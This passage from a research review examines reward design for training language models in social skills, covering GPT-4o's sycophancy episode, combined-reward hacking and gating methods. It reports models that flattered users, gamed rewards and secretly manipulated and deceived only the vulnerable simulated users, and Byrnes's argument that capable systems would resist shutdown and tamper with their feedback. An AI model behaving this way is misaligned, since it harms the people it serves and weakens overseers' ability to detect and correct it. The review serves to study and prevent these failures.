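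It is unclear how much the ratings were to blame. The update also included changes to the model's memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's early assessment is that each change may have contributed. OpenAI doesn't report training a version without the ratings for comparison. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback and says it plans to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

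The tests before the release also show the weakness of approval as a reward. OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried GPT-4o seemed to like it. The useful warning came from expert testers, whose opinions weren't part of the measure. Some of them felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the users' positive signals. It later called this the wrong decision. A trial that counts thumbs-ups can't expose a model that has learned to collect them, because the fault raises its score. RLVER's main evaluation had a similar weakness.

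The episode involved real users of a widely used product, so it is better evidence than most of what researchers have on reaction rewards. But it was an accident, not an experiment, and OpenAI changed several things at once.

### Manipulation of simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, in settings that resemble practical uses. The models reliably learned extreme ways of gaming the feedback, including manipulation and deception.

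Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify those users and target them, while behaving appropriately with everyone else. This makes the problem hard to find, because a developer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations will see two with vulnerable users on average, and has a 13% chance of seeing none.

Picking out the vulnerable users also takes a kind of social understanding. The model has to infer from a few messages what a person will accept, which is literal theory of mind, and then act on that inference, which is functional theory of mind. A model with better social understanding could presumably find these people faster, so training a model to judge people better does not by itself make it treat them better.

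The model in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, by contrast, became more willing to reassure all its users, whether or not they were at fault. The difference may come from whether each model could tell which users wanted flattery. If the conversation doesn't reveal this, a policy can raise its average reward only by flattering more people, but if it does, the policy can flatter only those who will reward it. Widespread flattery should show up in an ordinary test, as sycophancy did once ChatGPT's users had the new GPT-4o, while selective flattery could go unnoticed for much longer.

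Researchers wrote the vulnerable users into these simulations, so the results show what models can learn in training, but not how often this would happen with real people. KARMA also became less truthful when trained on real people's votes, though this is weaker evidence.

### Silver and Sutton's proposal

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, are much more optimistic about rewards that come from consequences. In ordinary preference training, an expert judges an answer without seeing what it leads to. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that this limits what a system can learn, because it can't discover strategies the expert doesn't appreciate. They propose "grounded" rewards, which measure the effects of an action. A health assistant's reward could depend on the user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language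 tutor's on exam results.

People can supply grounded rewards too. A user might report whether a cake was tasty or how bad a headache is. Similarly, Ruth could report on Friday whether the assistant's advice had helped in Thursday's meeting. Her report would be a reaction reward, and better informed than a thumbs-up given as soon as she read the advice.

Silver and Sutton don't want a system to pursue one fixed number. They sketch a reward with two levels:

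1. At the lower level, the system learns to increase some combination of measured signals. For the goal "improve my fitness", these might be heart rate, sleep and steps taken.
2. At the upper level, the user's satisfaction adjusts the combination, so that a badly chosen reward can improve over time.

They see a safety benefit in this, because a system that notices people's concern or distress could change its behaviour without its developers having to foresee every problem. They suggest that in the thought experiment where an AI turns all of Earth's resources into paperclips, signs of human concern could change the reward long before that happened. They accept that systems which act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that their scheme doesn't guarantee perfect alignment with what people want. In a podcast interview about the proposal, Silver said that he didn't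 claim to have the answers and that making it safe would take an enormous amount of research.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objects that a capable system can control the human reactions that are meant to guide it. If its reward includes positive feedback, it can earn more by forcing people to give that feedback. If the reward includes signs of happiness and distress, it can earn more by changing people so that they show more happiness and less distress. Physical measurements have the same weakness. A system rewarded for a user's steps could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker.

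Byrnes doesn't think the upper level solves this. It chooses among combinations of signals, and he argues that a sufficiently capable system would find a dangerous way to maximise whichever one was chosen. He compares the combinations to a snake pit, where a more sophisticated method of choosing doesn't help because every option is bad. If user feedback is itself the overall goal, the first objection applies directly.

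Silver and Sutton disagree with Byrnes mainly about whether people will still be able to correct the system when its reward is wrong. Silver and Sutton expect correction by trial and error, much as people adjust the goals they set for one another. Byrnes expects a powerful system with long-term goals to treat correction as an obstacle and to stop people from switching it off or changing its goals. All three think the most capable systems need long-term goals, so Byrnes can't avoid the problem by recommending short-term ones.

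His argument is about future systems that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning. He considers the apparent kindness of today's language models some evidence that they really behave well, because they learned it from human text. Most of the policies in this field start from such models, and many training methods penalise a policy for drifting too far from its starting model. His most extreme scenarios therefore don't describe a 7-billion-parameter model learning to comfort a simulated person.

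A milder version of the problem has already appeared. Williams and Carroll's models learned to get good feedback by manipulating the people who gave it, though they didn't force anyone to do anything. The GPT-4o episode partly supports both sides. OpenAI noticed the fault and reversed it within days, as Silver and Sutton would hope. But users' approval, which would be the deciding criterion in the two-level scheme, had helped to cause the fault and then helped the model pass its tests.

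Silver and Sutton's best reply is that a reward can rely on facts that are harder to influence than a user's mood. A tutor can't flatter a student into passing a Spanish exam. This reply is weakest for social understanding, where the outcome that matters is often how someone feels, and the main evidence is what that person says. A developer could measure whether Ruth and Owen finish the report and still work together six months later. That would be harder to game than Ruth's rating of a single response, but it would provide very little data and depend on many things besides the assistant's advice.

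Byrnes's objection does not directly apply to hidden predictions of past conversations, because the people in them have already spoken. A system able to act in the world could still try to tamper with the stored transcripts. Preventing this is a computer security problem that also arises with answer keys for mathematics.

### Persuasion as a second use

Even if a prediction reward gives a policy no incentive to influence anyone, other people can use the finished model to influence people. Suppose a campaign wants Owen's vote. It could draft 50 messages, have a simulator predict his response to each, and send the one with the best predicted response. The simulator would only be predicting responses, as it was trained to do, but the campaign would be using those predictions to win his vote. A more accurate simulator would help the campaign choose a more effective message.

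Language models are already very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) compares AI systems with ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters, in four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised live for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

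These experiments compared AI systems with people, rather than models with and without training on social prediction, so they don't show that such training caused the advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI systems' advantage to producing more information, faster, which has little to do with reading people. After coaching, experts could tie with an AI limited to human writing speed and message length.

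Earlier results also leave it unclear how much a better model of each person would increase persuasion. According to the review in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a large 2025 study found that persuasion depended mainly on how rich in facts the messages were, and that personalisation had only small effects. But a 2024 study found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. Small effects from profiles don't rule out larger ones from simulators, because a profile is a much cruder guide to a person than a simulator that can predict their reply to a particular sentence.

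A developer could measure the risk directly by training two copies of a model, only one of them to predict people, and comparing how much each changes real people's opinions. Developers could also use the same simulators to protect users. Before releasing an assistant, a developer could have it talk to thousands of simulated users, a few of them vulnerable in the same way as Williams and Carroll's, and check whether it treats those few differently. The check would be only as reliable as the simulator's portrayal of vulnerable people, so developers would have a reason to improve the same predictions that a campaign would want.

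## Combining social rewards with reasoning rewards

An assistant that treats people well also has to be right. Suppose Ruth, still cross after the argument, gives the assistant her sales total for the report and asks whether Owen is wrong to dispute it. Owen is correct. A program can check whether the reply gives the right total, and a simulated Ruth can report how the reply makes her feel, so a developer could train on both rewards. But if the policy can earn either reward without the other, training may improve only the easier one.

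### Three designs

A developer can keep the rewards apart by using different prompts for each. Answers to maths problems are scored against an answer key, replies in conversations about feelings earn an emotion reward, and each training batch contains both. The ZenGen team assigned rewards by task in roughly this way. GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt, so a soothing reply to an upset user never competes with a correct proof. The policy can still game each reward on the prompts where it applies, and it may carry those habits over to other prompts. If it has learned to agree with everyone who is upset, nothing in its training discourages it from agreeing with Ruth about her total.

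Social rewards can influence training more than reasoning rewards even when each has the same number of prompts. A right-or-wrong reward often gives all eight responses to a prompt the same score, which produces no update, while emotion scores from 0 to 100 rarely tie. If half of the prompts are maths problems and two-thirds of those produce ties, social prompts make up about three-quarters of the prompts that affect training.

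A second design adds the two rewards for a single response. The reply to Ruth might earn 1 point for the correct total and up to 1 for pleasing her. A reply that is both correct and tactful earns the most, but a pleasant tone can also make up for a wrong total. Social-R1's reward has the same weakness, because it adds scores for reasoning to the score for the answer.

The developer can also train in two stages, one for each reward. Each response then has to satisfy only one reward, but the second stage doesn't reward the first skill. If the social stage comes last, the policy can raise its score by giving up accuracy, and the only limit is the penalty for drifting from its starting model, if there is one. If the reasoning stage comes last, the policy can lose its tact in the same way. DeepSeek compromised in R1's last stage by adding preference rewards only for the final 400 steps.

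### Whether the skills interfere

RLVER examines how a final training stage with purely social rewards affects reasoning. Wang and colleagues took a model that already had ordinary assistant training and rewarded it only according to simulated users' feelings, with no maths or code tasks. They tested it before and after this stage on MATH500 (500 maths problems), LiveCodeBench (programming) and IFEval (following explicit instructions).

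| Model | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.8 | 26.7 | 70.4 |
| PPO, direct replies | 76.2 | 33.3 | 72.3 |
| PPO, with reasoning | 76.6 | 28.0 | 68.6 |
| GRPO, direct replies | 77.4 | 30.0 | 72.1 |
| GRPO, with reasoning | 75.2 | 29.3 | 69.7 |

All four trained models solved fewer maths problems than the untrained model, by between 2 and 13 out of 500. This may be a small but real decline, but all four comparisons use the same score for the untrained model, so one lucky run of that model could produce the same pattern. Programming scores rose in every case. Instruction-following improved in the models that replied directly and got slightly worse in those that reasoned first.

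These changes are small compared with the models' gains in emotional support. The scores show that the model could still do maths when given a maths problem. They don't show whether it would have told Ruth that her total was wrong, because MATH500 doesn't include users who are upset or hoping for a particular answer.

Lu and colleagues' results also suggest that social and reasoning skills can coexist. Reinforcement learning on false-belief stories preserved a 7B model's ability to do school maths, while supervised training on the same stories did not, so the training method seems to matter more than the subject of the training data.

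The evidence on how reasoning training affects social skills is mixed. De Haan and colleagues found reasoning models less sensitive to the wording of theory-of-mind questions, while Ni and colleagues found R1 models usually worse than chat models at predicting disagreement among annotators. In Riemer and colleagues' repeated prisoner's dilemma, a model distilled from R1 did badly against a partner who copied its moves, although steady cooperation normally works well with such a partner. A result from one model in one game can't show that reasoning training makes models less cooperative, but such training evidently doesn't guarantee that they will cooperate when it benefits them.

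So there is little sign that learning one skill destroys the other. The clearer danger comes from rewarding both on the same response.

### Rewards that barely vary

When a developer adds several rewards together, GRPO computes each response's advantage from the total. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, showed that this favours whichever reward varies most. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between reward $i$ and the advantage is

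$$\text{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that reward and $\sigma$ that of the total.

Suppose half of the replies to Ruth give the correct total, so the correctness reward has a standard deviation of 0.5. The simulated Ruth's feelings, scored from 0 to 1, have a standard deviation of only 0.05. The sum of the two rewards then has a standard deviation of 0.502, and the advantage has a correlation of 0.995 with correctness and 0.10 with Ruth's feelings. A developer who meant the two to count equally would be training almost entirely on correctness. On an easier question that every reply gets right, only Ruth's feelings vary, so tiny differences in them determine every advantage.

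Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more, so GRPO mostly optimised that and neglected accuracy. A Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. In one example it restated the English sentence in simpler English, which scored 0.99 for readability.

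Their method, also called MO-GRPO, normalises each reward separately before adding them:

$$A_g^{\text{MO}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{R_i(o_g) - \text{mean}(R_i)}{\text{std}(R_i)}$$

Here $o_g$ is one response in the group and $K$ is the number of rewards. With two uncorrelated rewards, each now has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, with the advantage, regardless of the reward's scale. For the Llama model, GRPO lowered the accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60 while raising readability from 0.67 to 0.90. MO-GRPO raised both slightly, to 0.66 and 0.69. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, rated the MO-GRPO model's translations better than the untrained model's 68.8% of the time. It rated the GRPO model's translations better than the untrained model's 35.6% of the time.

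Normalisation solves the problem of scale, but it can also increase the credit a bad response gets. Suppose that out of eight replies to Ruth, four give the right total but annoy her, three are wrong and annoy her, and one is wrong but pleases her by taking her side. Under a plain sum, the four correct replies and the flattering one each score 1 and get an advantage of +0.77. MO-GRPO gives the flattering reply +2.65 for pleasing her and −1 for being wrong, or +1.65 overall. Each correct reply gets +1 for being right and −0.38 for annoying her, or +0.62 overall. The flattering reply gets more than twice the credit of a correct one because it is the only reply in the group that pleases her.

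### The easier reward wins

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, October 2026) analyses what happens when one reward is easier to earn than the other. Its model has a primary reward, such as correctness, and an auxiliary reward, each either 0 or 1. The policy chooses among three kinds of response: those that favour the auxiliary reward, those that favour the primary reward, and those that earn nothing.

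Compatibility, $\eta$, is the chance that a response earns both rewards. The primary success rate, $\rho$, is the chance that a response aimed at the primary reward earns that reward when it doesn't earn both. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.2, $\rho$ is 0.5, and the auxiliary reward is for pleasing Ruth. An "agreeable" reply always pleases her and is sometimes also correct. An "accurate" reply is an attempt to get the total right, and it may fail.

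| Outcome | Chance for agreeable reply | Chance for accurate reply | Reward if summed | Reward if pleasing counts only when correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and pleasing | 20% | 20% | 2 | 2 |
| Pleasing only | 80% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Correct only | 0% | 40% | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0% | 40% | 0 | 0 |

The accurate reply is correct 60% of the time and the agreeable one 20%. But with summed rewards, the agreeable reply averages 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and the accurate one averages 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. If pleasing Ruth counts only when the answer is correct, the agreeable reply earns 0.4 and the accurate one still earns 0.8.

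Li and colleagues prove that the first result holds very generally. Call a rule for combining rewards symmetric if swapping the two rewards never changes the total. Under any symmetric rule that gives more for one success than for none, and never gives less for two than for one, GRPO's average update drives the probability of the agreeable reply to 1, as long as $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1. The policy's starting preferences make no difference. The proof goes roughly as follows:

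1. Imagine a single random draw that decides whether both kinds of reply achieve both goals. In 20% of cases they do, and they earn the same. Otherwise the agreeable reply always earns 1, while the accurate one earns 1 half of the time and 0 the other half. The agreeable reply never earns less, and it earns more in (1 − 0.2)(1 − 0.5) = 40% of cases.
2. If the other rewards in a GRPO group stay the same, raising a response's reward never lowers its advantage. The agreeable reply therefore has the higher average advantage, whatever mixture of replies the policy currently gives.
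3. The reply that earns nothing has the lowest average advantage, and its probability falls towards zero.
4. Advantages average zero over the policy's responses. Once only two kinds of reply remain, the better-rewarded kind must have a positive average advantage and the other a negative one, so training keeps moving the policy towards the agreeable reply.

A developer who stops checking after the first improvement might wrongly conclude that the sum works. In one simulation, the policy began with 45% accurate replies and 5% agreeable ones. The accurate replies became more common at first, because they were already frequent and did better than replies that earned nothing. The agreeable replies later took over.

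The theorem does not specify how long this takes, and the simulated policy needed about a million updates with some settings. The theorem also assumes that the policy never gets better at working out totals, although real training is supposed to improve that skill. The most doubtful assumption for social rewards is that an agreeable reply always succeeds. If it pleased Ruth only half the time, its average total would be 0.7, below the accurate reply's 0.8. In RLVER, supportive replies raised the ordinary simulated users' scores only about half the time, so pleasing people may not always be the easier task, at least before training.

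### Smaller weights

The obvious remedy is to give less weight to pleasing Ruth. With a weight of 0.3, the agreeable reply gets an average reward of 0.50 and the accurate one gets 0.66. In this example, any weight below 0.5 gives the accurate reply the higher average reward.

GRPO undoes much of the effect of a small weight on the social reward when it divides by the standard deviation. Suppose none of eight replies is correct and two please Ruth. The two pleasing replies have an advantage of +1.73 whether the weight is 1, 0.1 or 0.001, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the reward. On hard questions, most groups contain no correct answer, so the policy is trained to please Ruth as strongly as it would be with a weight of 1. Li and colleagues simulated a case where accurate attempts succeeded 20% of the time and no reply could be both correct and pleasing, and training still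 favored the agreeable reply at a weight of 0.001.

### Trust-anchored gating

Li and colleagues propose to count the auxiliary reward only when the response has earned the primary one, a method they call trust-anchored gating. With a correctness reward $R_P$ and an auxiliary reward $R_A$, the combined reward is

$$R = R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. With $\lambda = 1$, a reply that is correct and pleasing earns 1, a correct reply that annoys Ruth earns 0.5, and anything incorrect earns 0. These are half the values in the last column of the table above, which makes no difference to GRPO. A flattering wrong answer can never score above its group's average, and Li and colleagues prove that in their model the accurate reply now wins from any starting point, for any positive $\lambda$, provided accurate attempts sometimes succeed.

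They tested this on maths problems with two auxiliary rewards. One rewarded answers shorter than 200 tokens, a limit that a correct solution can sometimes meet. The other was deliberately flawed and rewarded any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the problems have one. The table shows the results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Pass@4 is the share of problems for which at least one of four attempts is correct.

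| Training reward | Pass@4 with brevity reward | Average length in tokens | Pass@4 with negative-answer reward | Negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 | 4% |
| Plain sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 | 100% |
| Weighted 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 | 4% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 | 100% |
| Reward only if both succeed | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 | 76% |
| Gating | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 | 4% |

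Nine tokens are too few to do more than state an answer. When asked for the remainder when 46 to the power of 925 is divided by 21, a smaller model trained on the summed rewards wrote only "1", but the answer is 4. Even with gating and an auxiliary reward that is compatible with correctness, the 4B model's solutions were 44% shorter than with correctness alone, and its pass@4 was 5 points lower.

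MO-GRPO, which normalises each reward separately, collapsed in both tests. The theorem doesn't cover it, because it can treat two responses differently even when their totals are equal. Simulations suggest that it would also favour the agreeable reply in Ruth's case. It sometimes does better than a plain sum when the questions are easier. For example, it kept the accurate reply from some starting points when accurate attempts succeeded 90% of the time and at least about 18% of replies could earn both rewards.

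The smaller weight worked in one of the two tests on this model. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, every weight from 0.1 to 0.5 on negative answers eventually made nearly all answers negative. Rewarding only responses that succeed at both also failed, because a long correct solution then earns no more than a wrong one. Gating avoids this problem by giving a long correct solution part of the reward.

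The pattern was similar for programs that had to be correct and fast. The 4B model's pass@4 was 0.350 with a plain sum and 0.595 with gating. Many of the programs it wrote after training with the plain sum ran quickly but gave wrong results. With three rewards at once (correctness, brevity and negative answers), gating kept 90% of the accuracy that the 4B model had reached with the correctness reward alone.

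To decide which reward to trust, Li and colleagues train a copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps. They then measure how improbable each copy's typical responses are under the original model, and choose the reward that caused the least change. They expect a reward with an easy exploit to pull the model towards responses it would almost never have written, such as bare guesses. The method picked correctness in every case, although they acknowledge that a small change doesn't guarantee a good reward.

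Correctness should clearly come first for Ruth's total, even without this test. It is harder to choose between, for example, an answer key for beliefs, which may contain shortcuts, and the probability of a person's real reply. Li and colleagues leave open what to do when there are several primary rewards, or when none deserves priority.

### Weights that adapt

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar collapse when they weighted accuracy, format and length control equally on maths problems. In five training steps, the summed reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The policy had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers. Recovery is difficult once such answers fill most groups, because few correct ones remain to reinforce.

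Instead of a gate, they use weights that change during training. A reward's weight rises for any of three reasons:

- Its average is below that of the other rewards.
- It varies a lot relative to its average.
- It has stopped improving or is getting worse.

The method calculates each reward's weight by multiplying three numbers, one for each reason, then rescales the weights so that they average 1. If the format and length rewards were near their maximum and the accuracy reward was low, most of the weight would move to accuracy.

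A 4B Qwen3 model's average accuracy on three maths benchmarks was 55.9% before training, 37.5% after training with equal reward weights and 60.7% after training with adaptive weights. However, the adaptive-weight model complied with the required format less often than the equal-weight model (70.2% against 94.4%) and scored lower on length control. The equal-weight model did better on the average of all three criteria, 75.4 against 66.8. Whether the adaptive weights helped depends on how much more accuracy matters than format and length. The main comparison also has no model trained on accuracy alone, so it doesn't show whether the additional rewards reduced accuracy.

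For social rewards, this method has a weakness that gating doesn't. By default, it raises the weight of whichever reward is behind, regardless of the reason. Suppose the policy gives the correct total 90% of the time, but Ruth's satisfaction stays at 30% because she doesn't like being told that Owen was right. The weight on her satisfaction goes up, which puts more pressure on the policy to agree with her. A developer can set a fixed preference for correctness, but must then choose how strong to make it. As with fixed weights, the advantage of a pleasing reply in groups with no correct answer would still not depend on the weight. Li and colleagues did not test Yuan and colleagues' method, but they did test another that changes the weight during training, raising it for the auxiliary reward when fewer than half of the responses earn that reward and lowering it when more do. On the 4B model,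 it did about as badly as a plain sum in both maths tests.

### Human examples as the second reward

The second reward doesn't have to come from a judge or a simulated user. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) train a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell human-written responses from the policy's. The reward is

$$R = c \cdot D$$

where $c$ is 1 if the response passes the check and 0 if not, and $D$ is the probability, according to the discriminator, that a person wrote it. This is another kind of gate. A wrong answer earns nothing, however human it looks.

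The researchers first tried the method on 22,000 faulty programs with human corrections. Ordinary training with verifiable rewards produced code that passed its tests, but the model often rewrote the whole program despite instructions not to. With the discriminator, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the changes were about as small as the human corrections. Training with the discriminator alone also produced small changes but did not improve accuracy, so the tests were still needed.

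The discriminator keeps learning during training, which may make it harder to exploit than a fixed judge. If a policy began every reply to an upset person by naming their feelings, and people did this only sometimes, the discriminator could learn to recognise the habit and the reward for it would fall. But the method can't encourage qualities that the human examples lack. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, people who felt empathy often failed to express it, so a policy that copied their messages would fail in the same way.

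Damani and colleagues also trained models to write stories, with an LLM judging whether each story was better than a human one. The share that were better rose from 2% to 22%, according to a stronger judge not used in training. The stories were also more varied than those from ordinary training. This is the closest of their experiments to a social task, because no program can check whether a story is good. But the gate then depends on an LLM's subjective judgment, which verifiable rewards were supposed to avoid.

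### Where gating gives no help

None of these experiments combined correctness with a reward for how a person feels. The auxiliary rewards were for qualities such as short answers, fast programs, readable translations and correct format. These have simple exploits, such as writing only nine tokens, which a policy can find quickly. A simulated user's feelings may be harder to raise, so training on a plain sum of the two rewards might fail more slowly or less completely. The failure might also be harder to notice, because a warm, fluent reply with the wrong total is less obviously broken than a nine-token answer.

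Gating also needs an answer to check, and much of the advice people want from a socially skilled assistant has none. Suppose Ruth asks whether she should apologise to Owen. If the program treats every reply as incorrect, all replies earn 0 and the policy learns nothing. If it treats every reply as correct, the total reward depends only on the social reward, as it would without a gate.

Even when there is an answer to check, the gate can't correct a faulty social score. Two replies might both give Ruth the right total, but one also tells her that Owen should have explained himself better and that she has every reason to be angry. If the simulated Ruth likes this, that reply earns more. Reducing $\lambda$ may not help. If all eight replies in a group are correct and four of them flatter her, GRPO gives those four an advantage of +1 and the others −1 for any positive $\lambda$. As the policy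 gets better at the checkable part, more of its remaining training depends on the social score.

On questions the policy can't yet answer, by contrast, every reply is wrong and earns 0, so the policy gets no practice in being tactful about problems it finds difficult. An assistant that can't solve someone's problem probably needs tact more than one that can, but this method would train tact only on correct replies.

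### Errors in the check

A gate can fail if its check accepts wrong responses. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study verifiers that accept every correct response but also some wrong ones. Both get the same reward, so training can raise the acceptance rate while correctness falls. If wrong responses make up a large share of the accepted ones, they also contribute more to each update, which can make the problem worse. In their simulations, correctness improved when 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

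They also prove that a developer can't detect the problem from the training record alone. Suppose two developers use the same answer key, starting model and prompts, but every answer in the key is right for the first developer and some are wrong for the second. The program gives the same rewards in both cases, so the two records of prompts, responses and scores will follow the same pattern. No analysis of the records can distinguish the two cases, however much data the developers collect. For the same reason, a developer can't tell from a simulated Ruth's scores whether the replies she liked would have helped a real person.

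More information about correctness has to come from outside. Moya and colleagues propose audits, in which someone finds out whether a sample of the accepted responses are really correct. The training then works like this:

1. For the accepted responses that turn out to be wrong, compute the change in the policy's parameters that would make them less probable.
2. Remove the part of that change that would affect the overall acceptance rate.
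3. Add what remains to the ordinary update.

The correction does not change the acceptance rate, so any probability it removes from wrong accepted responses goes to correct accepted ones. This is exactly true only for very small updates.

The researchers tested the method on a small language model that had to replace a sequence of digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. GRPO then brought the acceptance rate on new prompts to 99.4%, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct. Auditing every accepted response raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

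Partial auditing has a very large effect here, but the task has only one easy exploit, so a modest sample is enough to reveal it. A social reward may have many exploits, some of which work only on a few vulnerable users, as in Williams and Carroll's experiments. Auditing random conversations would rarely find those.

The assumption that the verifier accepts every correct response also does not hold for social answer keys. For example, the key to the Social IQa question about Ash rejected the answer people found most plausible. Moya and colleagues note that when a verifier rejects some correct answers, total correctness can fall even as accepted errors become rarer. To detect this, a developer would have to audit some rejected responses as well as accepted ones.

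The cost of auditing would depend on who does it. Auditing a quarter of a training run of 12,800 conversations, like those in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, would take 3,200 human judgments. An auditor could check Ruth's total against the sales figures. To check whether a reply helped her, the developer would need to ask real people in her position, preferably some days later, when they would judge more than whether the reply took their side.
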